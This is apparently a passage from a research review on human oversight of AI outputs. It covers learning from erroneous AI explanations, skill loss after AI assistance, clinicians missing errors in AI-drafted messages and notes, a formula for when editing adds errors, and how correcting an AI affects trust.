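Wrong information does not always harm learners, as Nagashima and colleagues (2026) note in a paper on AI tutors, citing research on worked examples that contain errors. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that people learned more from incorrect AI explanations of maths problems than from seeing only the correct answer, but less than from correct explanations. Some of the incorrect explanations had arithmetic mistakes and the wrong final answer, but presumably the rest of the method was often sound enough to be useful.

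In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them 12 maths problems. One group received accurate AI feedback, one received feedback with errors half the time, one received feedback that always contained errors, and one received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always accurate improved significantly more than those who received none, and, surprisingly, so did learners whose feedback always contained errors.

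The group with constant errors was also more confused and spent more time on the problems than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result, which would support the prediction that dealing with errors leads to deeper processing. But the trial did not compare learners who corrected the feedback with learners who only read it, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

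The advantage was not significant when only half the feedback contained errors. People who receive one faulty explanation after another have good reason to become suspicious. A live tool is usually right, so its errors are less expected. This makes it more like the mixed feedback than the feedback that was always wrong, though most live tools would contain fewer errors than either. Learners who knew more beforehand were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, so newcomers may benefit less from an error than people who already know the subject.

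People cannot learn by correcting an error they do not notice. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied 177 people learning introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make certain factual mistakes. Participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine and received a small bonus for reporting problems. They had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

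Participants who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who saw no errors. The errors lowered scores more for participants who knew less about statistics. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which does not work for someone who knows little or is mistaken.

This is very different from the result in Steinbach and colleagues' trial. One study tested improvement after a set of lessons, while the other tested people on practice problems that the chatbot's errors directly affected. People may also have noticed errors at different rates. Feedback on a maths problem often contains steps that a learner can check, while a false statement about statistics may look just like a true one. A fabricated definition in a live tool is more like the statistics chatbot's errors, and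 the listener has no time to look it up in a textbook.

Researchers have also tried making correction part of the lesson. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026), Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues had ten university students correct English sentences in which an AI had deliberately misused a word or idiom. The students then spent three minutes explaining the correction to another AI, which played a beginner and asked questions. They learned other words with a version of the system without a language model.

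The students tended to remember more of the words they had taught to the AI when tested three and seven days later, but there was no clear advantage immediately after the lesson. One student did much worse with the AI and found it stressful, and ten people are too few for a reliable estimate of the benefit. The students also knew that every sentence contained a mistake, and the application showed them the right correction after five failed attempts, while users of live captions have neither advantage. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from correcting the sentence and how much from explaining it afterwards.

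### What people can do later without the AI

People who use live notes or explanations may later have to discuss the subject without them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants, on how AI help affects later unaided work. People first solved a series of problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

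| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems. They also skipped more, although not significantly more in the second experiment. The first experiment probably overstates the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but someone with poor maths could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI became available, and the difference in solving rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

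The reading experiment is the closest to a live tool because it tested whether people could answer questions about a text. But participants read at their own pace and took the test minutes after using the AI. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the AI the correct solutions, so participants had no errors to correct. The experiments therefore show that accepting good answers has a drawback, but they did not test whether checking bad ones would reduce it.

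In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. Similarly, students in the note-taking study learned least from the version that left them the least to do.

But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to use it in each way. Those who had access to the AI but did not use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without access. Neither group used the AI, so it cannot easily explain the gap between them. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. All the groups scored similarly on the first test, but it had only three easy problems and might not have revealed such differences.

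Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. They varied how much it cost to ask an AI for help, and people asked more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse after the AI was gone, and those who had put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. People's scores with the AI were also too high an estimate of how well they could do without it. Judging how well a student followed a lecture from a good set of AI-assisted notes could lead to the same overestimate.

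AI help does not always reduce what people can do on their own. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several experiments with conflicting results. Shen and Tamkin found that professional software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes, who tested 211 people under supervision, found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

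How people used the AI may account for some of the disagreement. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with it. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while people who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The researchers made both comparisons after the fact, and participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

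## How many errors do people catch when they can edit?

People can fix an error only if they notice it and think it is worth changing. Suppose the listener at the engineer's meeting checks the "recall" card before it goes into the shared notes. She can delete the sentence about a safety fault because it is on the card. But the card leaves out that the drop affected only night-time images, and she will add this only if she remembers it.

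Most of the studies below used written drafts and no live event. They measured reliance or the quality of the final text, and none tested the editors' comprehension. The closest example to live use is software that listens to medical consultations, but doctors usually edit its notes after the conversation ends.

### Why errors survive editing

People editing a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied nine eye doctors answering 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited an AI draft, and a third told the AI what to change. One draft advised patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The doctor noticed the difference from the two weeks he would have advised, but left the draft alone because it was "not completely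 wrong". Another doctor said the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking".

Accepting a draft is also less work than changing it. The doctors who directly edited drafts changed only 34 of the 144. Those 34 took an average of 50 seconds, about the same as the 52 seconds it took to write an answer from scratch. The averages imply that an unchanged draft took about 21 seconds, so a doctor who changed a draft lost nearly all the time it could have saved. Some of the difference between changed and unchanged drafts may be because the changed ones answered harder questions.

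When doctors could tell the AI what to change, they revised 51 drafts, although each took 85 seconds on average. They still rated this method the least demanding, so how hard a correction feels may matter as well as how long it takes.

A draft can pass on errors and still be better than what a person would have written without it. Although the doctors left most drafts alone, other doctors who didn't know how the answers had been produced rated those based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. Busy doctors also leave things out when they write their own answers, which averaged only 90 characters, compared with 335 for directly edited drafts.

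Whether editing an AI draft saves time depends on how much of it needs changing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, says small edits are easier than writing a message, but changing 75% of a draft may take longer than starting again. He guesses that drafts would help substantially only if doctors had to change less than 30% of the text. The researchers have not yet timed doctors to test this. Their paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), also describes the risk that doctors send patients poor text without editing it.

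Obvious faults at least prompt people to rewrite. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners wrote audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. They deleted and rewrote more when the AI's draft was poor, and worked faster with less effort when it was good. But their edits could still stay close to the draft's wording, and they did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

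Omissions are harder to deal with because there is nothing on the page to correct. In one of the Dartmouth conversations, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The doctor had to think of that question independently, because checking the sentence about diet would not have led to it.

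In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors made 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions in the drafts they edited directly. The low number of additions is weak evidence that they missed omissions, because the drafts were often too long and may have had little missing.

### A missed emergency

In a 2025 simulation with invented patients, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to see how many doctors would correct them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed drafts answering 18 messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors. The team measured reliance by what the physicians sent, and trust through a survey afterwards.

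Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the error properly. Seven to nine of the 20 (35% to 45%) sent the draft without any edits, so at least four edited it but left the error in. Edits to a draft are therefore poor evidence that the editor has found what is wrong with it.

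On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Only five noticed the child's emergency. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the number of errors. The physicians also all worked from drafts, so it is unclear how many would have recognised the emergency if they had read the child's symptoms and written their own reply.

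At work, clinicians can ignore a draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports an automated check of drafts for 1,570 real messages, of which clinicians had used only 132. The check found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so clinicians seem to have chosen the better drafts. But a few kinds of omission were slightly more common in the drafts they used. The largest difference, 1.1 percentage points, was in failures to recommend more urgent care. Among 132 drafts, that is one or two cases and could easily be chance.

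### False text added to a right answer

Editing also allows people to combine their own work with the AI's. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its policies, such as those on maternity leave and hotel bookings. The screen showed the relevant policy document beside an AI suggestion. Four of the suggestions were hallucinations that fitted the question but had no support in the document. They came from Flan-T5-XXL, a model much weaker than current ones, so the study is now more useful for understanding how people handled the errors than what kind of errors the model made.

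Participants used the AI's text in about 92% of tasks where it was right and 13% where it was a hallucination. They were much better at rejecting errors than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study were at fixing them. One likely reason is that the participants had the correct information in front of them and instructions to check it.

Even so, their average answer quality, scored on six yes-or-no questions, fell from 5.77 to 4.34 when the suggestion was a hallucination. Copying false text cannot explain the whole drop, because people rarely did it. Without a usable suggestion, they had to write the answer themselves. The questions also differed, because Ashktorab and colleagues had selected four that the model failed on, and these may have been harder for people too. The correct answer to one of them was to admit not knowing and refer the employee to a manager.

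Some people combined the AI's false text with a correct answer. On a question about booking a hotel for a personal trip, one participant kept the AI's assurance that an employee could "of course" use the company credit card, then added the correct rule, which was to pay with a personal card. An employee reading this would get contradictory instructions. The response is also hard to count as accepting or rejecting the AI's answer, since the participant did both.

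Another participant, who had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, first wrote that they did not have the information. After seeing the suggestion, they submitted a reworded version of its false claim about benefits for retired employees who take a new job. Requiring people to answer first, a cognitive forcing function, did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations overall.

That participant never pressed the button for copying the AI's text. Raters compared the final answers with the AI's suggestions and judged that people had used the AI's text in 142 tasks. In 45 of these, the participant had not pressed the button, so counting only button presses would have missed almost a third of the cases.

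### Sceptics catch more errors

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 people in the US checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. A statement above each table gave the company's emissions for a particular year, "according to the AI", and the person marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. The experiment measured reliance on the AI, and the task was not live.

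People with more negative attitudes to AI and automation caught the most errors. They also rejected more of the correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, although people aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger adults.

A week before the task, the researchers measured attitudes in a survey that only 1,230 of the participants completed. They did not change anyone's attitude, so the result does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their checking. It does suggest a problem for voluntary tools, because people who choose to use one probably like AI more than average and may be worse at catching its errors.

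Seeing errors early on did not seem to make people more careful. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all right for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Offering a bonus for the most accurate 10% also made no clear difference.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This changed the kind of mistakes they made more than the number. They flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to flag errors. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors.

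Beck and colleagues think the extra effort discouraged people from flagging errors. It may also have kept people from changing correct figures, because someone who searches the table for a replacement may find that the AI was right. The effort would probably discourage people more during a talk, since they can miss what comes next while they stop to type, as Kuhn and colleagues' caption editors did.

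How often people caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand which emissions counted, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. Recognising that it was right required knowledge of two ways to measure emissions from electricity.

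A reader can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers. The mistake on the "recall" card is in the word's meaning, so it is more like the errors that only 31% of people caught. It is worse in one respect, because the card doesn't include the rules for deciding which meaning applies.

### When checking adds errors

Editors can also change things that were right. Whether checking improves a draft depends on three quantities:

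final error rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Here p is the draft's error rate, d is the share of errors the editor fixes, and f is the share of correct items the editor makes wrong. The first part of the formula gives the errors that remain, and the second gives the errors the editor adds.

In a hypothetical draft of 1,000 items, 100 are wrong. An editor who fixes 30% of the errors leaves 70. If she also makes 2% of the 900 correct items wrong, she adds 18 errors, for a total of 88. If she makes 4% of them wrong, she adds 36, for a total of 106, so the edited version has more errors than the draft even though she fixed 30.

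Checking only helps if the editor fixes more errors than she adds:

pd > (1 − p)f

In the example, she breaks even when she spoils 3.3% of the correct items. If the tool improves so that only 2% of its items are wrong, and she still fixes 30% of the errors, the break-even point falls to 0.6%. An editor who helped when the tool was poor can therefore do harm once it is good, even if she is just as careful as before. If people also become less vigilant when errors are rare, d will fall as well.

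In Biro and colleagues' simulation, p is 4 in 18, or 22%, and d is about one third. If the physicians added no errors to the 14 sound drafts, their editing reduced the share of faulty replies from 22% to about 15%.

The formula gives every error the same weight, so a misspelled medicine counts as much as a missed emergency. It also needs a list of items to mark as right or wrong. Omissions don't appear in the draft, so to include them, a researcher first has to decide what the draft should have contained.

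### Notes from medical consultations

Ambient scribes record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the medical note. They resemble live captions more than the tools above do, and the doctor has the advantage of having been in the conversation.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost et al., 2026) reports a two-month trial of such a tool with real patients in 2024. Physicians who used the tool assessed 356 of the notes it drafted for them, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misplaced or misattributed details from the conversation in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

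These figures include only the errors that physicians noticed when the researchers asked them to look. In everyday use, they may have looked less carefully. The tool's supplier had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians left 14.9% of these unchanged. In the typical note, they changed 9% of the words. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects differences in writing style as well as care.

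Physicians found no problems in 68% of the drafts they assessed, so a note they left unchanged may have been correct. Taylor and colleagues did not check the final notes, so the trial shows how often the drafts had errors but not how many errors remained after editing. A survey of family doctors in the UK, *Ambient AI in primary care*, also doesn't show how many errors remained. Of 141 doctors who used these tools, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% said they corrected 10% or less.

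*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final notes from 200 real consultations. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study shows what clinicians change but not how often they edit. The 73 clinicians had made 1,804 separate changes, which the researchers grouped into 713 passages.

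| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Certainty of a statement | 4.1% |
| Politeness or empathy | 3.1% |

Most edits concerned medical facts, and some corrected errors. For example, one clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Other edits made a claim less certain, such as by changing "due to" to "likely due to". Clinicians also moved text around, shortened it and replaced patients' everyday language with medical terms. One passage could fall into several categories.

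Almost a third of the 1,804 changes were insertions, so clinicians added things the drafts had left out. These insertions may have ranged from single words to whole histories. Clinicians who remember a conversation are more likely to notice what is missing than someone who has only the draft. But Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct, so we can't calculate d or f from their results.

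Some clinicians avoid heavy editing by using the tool only for the parts of a note where they consider it reliable, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. This lowers the error rate of the text they have to check without requiring them to catch more errors.

The best-known evidence that checking works comes from older dictation software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI-assisted medical records, reports that human checking reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those numbers come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which compared 217 notes from 2016 with the original recordings. Doctors dictated the notes to a speech recogniser, professional transcriptionists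 edited the text, and the doctors then reviewed and signed it.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Errors of all kinds | Missing words as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser's text | 63.6% | 8,161 | 34.7% |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 461 | 37.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 7.8% | 328 | 40.5% |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, and doctors then reduced it to 21. Ambient scribes usually send the draft straight to the doctor, so the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is a poor guide to how well doctors using them would do. Doctors removed about half of the significant errors they received, but transcriptionists had already missed those errors, which were probably harder to find than the ones in a raw draft.

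Missing words were slightly more likely than other errors to remain after both rounds of checking. The final text had 4.7% as many missing-word errors as the original, compared with 3.7% for added words and 2.1% for nonsensical substitutions, such as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5" days. A missing word is harder to spot than nonsense when the sentence still reads fluently. Both checks missed an omission in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor had said to take it every four hours as needed for pain, but the signed note left out "as needed".

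These were missing words in dictated text, but an ambient scribe can leave out a whole topic. O'Kane and colleagues consider such omissions especially hard to catch. They cite research in which hallucinations made up 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes, while the notes omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. But omissions accounted for most of the errors, and a doctor who rereads only the note cannot see them.

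## Does being able to correct an AI raise or lower trust in it?

Someone who corrects the "recall" card at the engineer's meeting has just seen the term explainer make a mistake, so she may trust it less. But she also knows she can fix the next mistake, which may make her more willing to keep using it. Experiments support both predictions. In some experiments, people chose an imperfect algorithm more often when they could adjust its output. In others, people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less than people who only pointed them out.

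The experiments that found a rise mostly measured reliance, by recording whether people used the algorithm, while those that found a fall measured trust with a questionnaire. None of the studies below used a live tool.

### Choosing an algorithm you can adjust

People often stop using an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it.

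Participants predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could base their predictions on a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, so a student it placed at the 60th percentile might really be near the 42nd or the 78th. Participants had to accept or reject the model for the whole task before they saw any of its forecasts. The first experiment had 288 people in a laboratory, and the second had 816 online.

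| How far people could change the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 47% |
| By any amount, for 10 of the 20 students | 73% | Not tested |
| By up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| By up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| By up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

The size of the permitted change made little difference. A limit of 2 percentiles could reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if someone always moved forecasts in the right direction. People with this limit changed forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles. They seem to have wanted some control, but not necessarily much.

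Being able to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of participants who chose a human's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. So the effect may have little to do with how people feel about software.

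Greater use did not always come with greater trust. The researchers found no notable differences in people's confidence in the model in the first two experiments, but they did in a third, with 818 people. They assigned each person a way of using the model for ten forecasts, then let everyone choose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and had more confidence in the model relative to their confidence in themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it.

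However, the people who could not adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never learned how inaccurate their forecasting was. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why these people preferred their own judgement.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic test with a different task, in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. People again chose the model more often when they could adjust it. Some also saw charts of how the weather, the time and other factors affected the model's predictions, but the charts did not significantly change how many people chose it.

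### When greater use is a mistake

Whether people should use an algorithm more depends on how accurate it is compared with them. In the second round of the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who relied on their own judgement were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles. Those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2, and those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9. People who rejected the model were therefore relying on it too little, and the option to adjust it helped to correct this. Those who could adjust it without limit were off by 20.3, more than the other two groups that used the model, because they moved further from its forecasts.

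If the model were off by an average of 30 percentiles, someone who is off by 24.5 without help should reject it, because changes of up to 2 percentiles could reduce its average error only to 28. If the small amount of control persuaded her to use it anyway, she would be over-relying on it. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people might not accept a model much worse than the one in their study, but they did not test such a model.

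They also note that larger adjustments may help when people have knowledge the model lacks. A listener who has followed the engineer's talk often has such knowledge. In the bicycle experiment, 68 people outperformed the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Some probably did so by chance, since small changes to 20 predictions will sometimes improve them, but others may have spotted real weaknesses in the model.

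An edit button could therefore make people more willing to use a live term explainer whether or not its definitions are good. Increased use would not show that the button had made people better at deciding which cards to accept.

### Correcting obvious mistakes

As they worked, the forecasters could not see which predictions were wrong. Someone who fixes a label or a misspelled name can see the error, which may affect her opinion of the tool differently.

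In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, and in 18 photographs they had put a box around something other than a face or left a face unboxed.

About half of the participants corrected the boxes by deleting wrong ones and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs, and added a 45-second pause to make this believable. The other participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and thought their answers would go to the researchers. The system did not learn from anyone. In each group, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some people, fell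 from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with three statements, including "The system performs reliably." Those who had corrected the boxes trusted the system significantly less and thought it was less accurate. This was true whether its accuracy had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The effect on trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

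Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors made the errors more memorable, because people spent longer on a wrong result than on a right one. This is plausible, and MeetMap's users were also more critical of the AI's cards when they had to build the map themselves. But the people who corrected boxes, unlike the others, had also been led to expect that the system would learn, so either the correcting or the expectation could have affected their trust.

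### A partial repeat

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of being told that it would learn. In the first of three experiments, 107 people judged the face detector, which was now right 80% of the time in every round. Some corrected the boxes, and others only marked results as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from them and told others that it would not. The researchers reused data from 2020 for two of the four combinations, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

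The other two experiments used short extracts from textbooks. A classifier labelled each extract as history or computer science, again with 80% accuracy, and showed the five words that most influenced its choice. One group gave the system no feedback, another corrected its labels and rated its words, and a third did both and also chose words they thought were more relevant. The third experiment changed the order of the extracts, in case this had affected the results of the second.

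In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if correcting had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Experiment | People | Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy | Effect of feedback on trust | Perceived accuracy over the three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 107 | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant | Fell |
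| Text, fixed order | 144 | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Rose |
| Text, varied order | 94 | Not significant (p = 0.422) | Not significant (p = 0.226) | Rose |

These results don't support the paper's abstract, which states that correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". The first experiment found no significant effect on either measure, and the system's accuracy never changed. The abstract's statement describes the 2020 experiment. The borderline p-value for perceived accuracy also seems slightly too low, since the reported test result, F(1, 103) = 3.71, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057.

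Correcting boxes did significantly affect answers to one other question, about how the system had changed over the three rounds. People who corrected the boxes answered more negatively than those who only marked results right or wrong. But this result was only just significant, with a p-value just under 0.05, and it was one of three outcomes the researchers tested. If correcting had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of at least one appearing significant.

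The main evidence that correcting errors lowers trust is the 2020 experiment. The newer experiment weakens the claim but doesn't refute it, because with 107 people it had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the one found in 2020. Telling people that the system would learn also made no significant difference, so there is little evidence that disappointed expectations caused the earlier result.

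The third experiment has a smaller problem. The researchers excluded ten of its 104 participants for inaccurate answers, but the figures reported for the trust test imply that it included all 104. They do not explain the discrepancy, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

If correcting does lower trust, this isn't necessarily bad. The researchers had excluded people who often failed to recognise the face detector's errors, so participants already had enough information to judge it fairly, and a further loss of trust was unjustified. But users of live tools miss many errors and may overestimate a tool's accuracy, so a memorable correction could bring their trust closer to what the tool deserves. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with more negative attitudes to AI also caught the most errors.

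### Matters of fact and matters of judgement

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting affects people differently depending on whether the errors are objective. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting one means fixing an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history textbook is partly a matter of opinion, so someone who changes them may feel that she is bringing the system closer to her own way of thinking, and may not think less of it for needing the changes. This could also explain why people liked being able to adjust forecasts, which involves judgement too.

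The 2026 experiments give this explanation little support. None of them found a significant effect on trust, so there is no difference between faces and text to explain on that measure. The text experiments also included objective corrections, since every extract came from either a history or a computer science textbook. People who corrected wrong labels did not trust the system significantly less than those who gave no feedback.

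Drawing a box also takes more work than changing a label, and only the text system showed reasons for its decisions. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity on its own. They also did not test which errors people remembered. Perceived accuracy fell over time for faces and rose for text in all groups, including people who corrected nothing, so something other than correcting must have caused those trends.

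*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that fit the explanation even less well. In each, 180 participants imagined sorting their boss's email with the help of a classifier, and reviewed 20 emails it had labelled as hockey or baseball. The classifier got 15 labels right in the first experiment and 18 in the second. Some participants gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected each label, and others chose three words that the classifier should use. Half of the participants also saw the three words that had influenced the classifier most.

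With the weaker classifier, both kinds of feedback raised trust. If the explanation were right, correcting labels should have lowered trust, because whether an email is about hockey is a matter of fact. Choosing words is a matter of judgement, yet people who did this had a lower opinion of the classifier's accuracy than people who gave no feedback. With the better classifier, feedback had no significant overall effect on trust, but people who had to choose words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who saw no words and gave no feedback.

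### Past mistakes and future improvement

Some of the conflict may come from differences in what researchers asked. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the classifier to sort their boss's email, which is a question about how it will perform in the future. The statement "The system performs reliably" is more about what people have just seen. Someone who has corrected several mistakes may think the system has done badly so far but will improve. This would explain why people who chose words for the weaker classifier trusted it more but rated it as less accurate.

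Participants expected the classifier to improve. The researchers told those who gave feedback that it would take effect after the 20 emails, and 82% of those who gave it to the weaker classifier expected it to correctly label an email it had previously got wrong. So did 53% of those who had given none, some of whom thought the software would learn from its own mistakes. One participant with the better classifier wrote that "the machine gains consciousness".

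Some of the optimism was justified. When the researchers later applied the feedback, the weaker classifier's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with chosen words. The better classifier, already 94.4% accurate, gained only about one percentage point.

People may also see improvement where there is none. In the 2026 face experiment, people who thought the system was learning were asked to rate the statement that it used their feedback correctly. They gave it an average of 4.7 out of 7, although the system used none of their feedback. Some NavSight users believed that changing the app's settings had made it more accurate, but they had no way to check. In a live tool, correcting a card may change only that card. A listener who thinks she has taught the explainer what "recall" means might trust it more than she should and check the next card less carefully.

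The opposite problem arises when people can tell that the software has ignored their corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people trusted a decision process more if it took their views into account, but less if someone asked for their views and then ignored them. It is unclear how far this applies to software, since trust in the face detector was lower even when its accuracy rose after people's corrections.

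### Explanations that people cannot answer

Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that explaining the weaker classifier's decisions made people more frustrated and less trusting. Letting people give feedback had the opposite effect, so they were most frustrated and least trusting when they got an explanation but could not respond to it. The two disadvantages seem to have simply added up, since there was no sign that explanations did more harm when people could not respond.

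The explanations were unpopular because they accurately highlighted the words the classifier had used, and people could see that many were bad choices. An invented explanation, like the one on the "recall" card, can hide poor reasoning, so a listener may not feel frustrated or see a need for a way to correct it.

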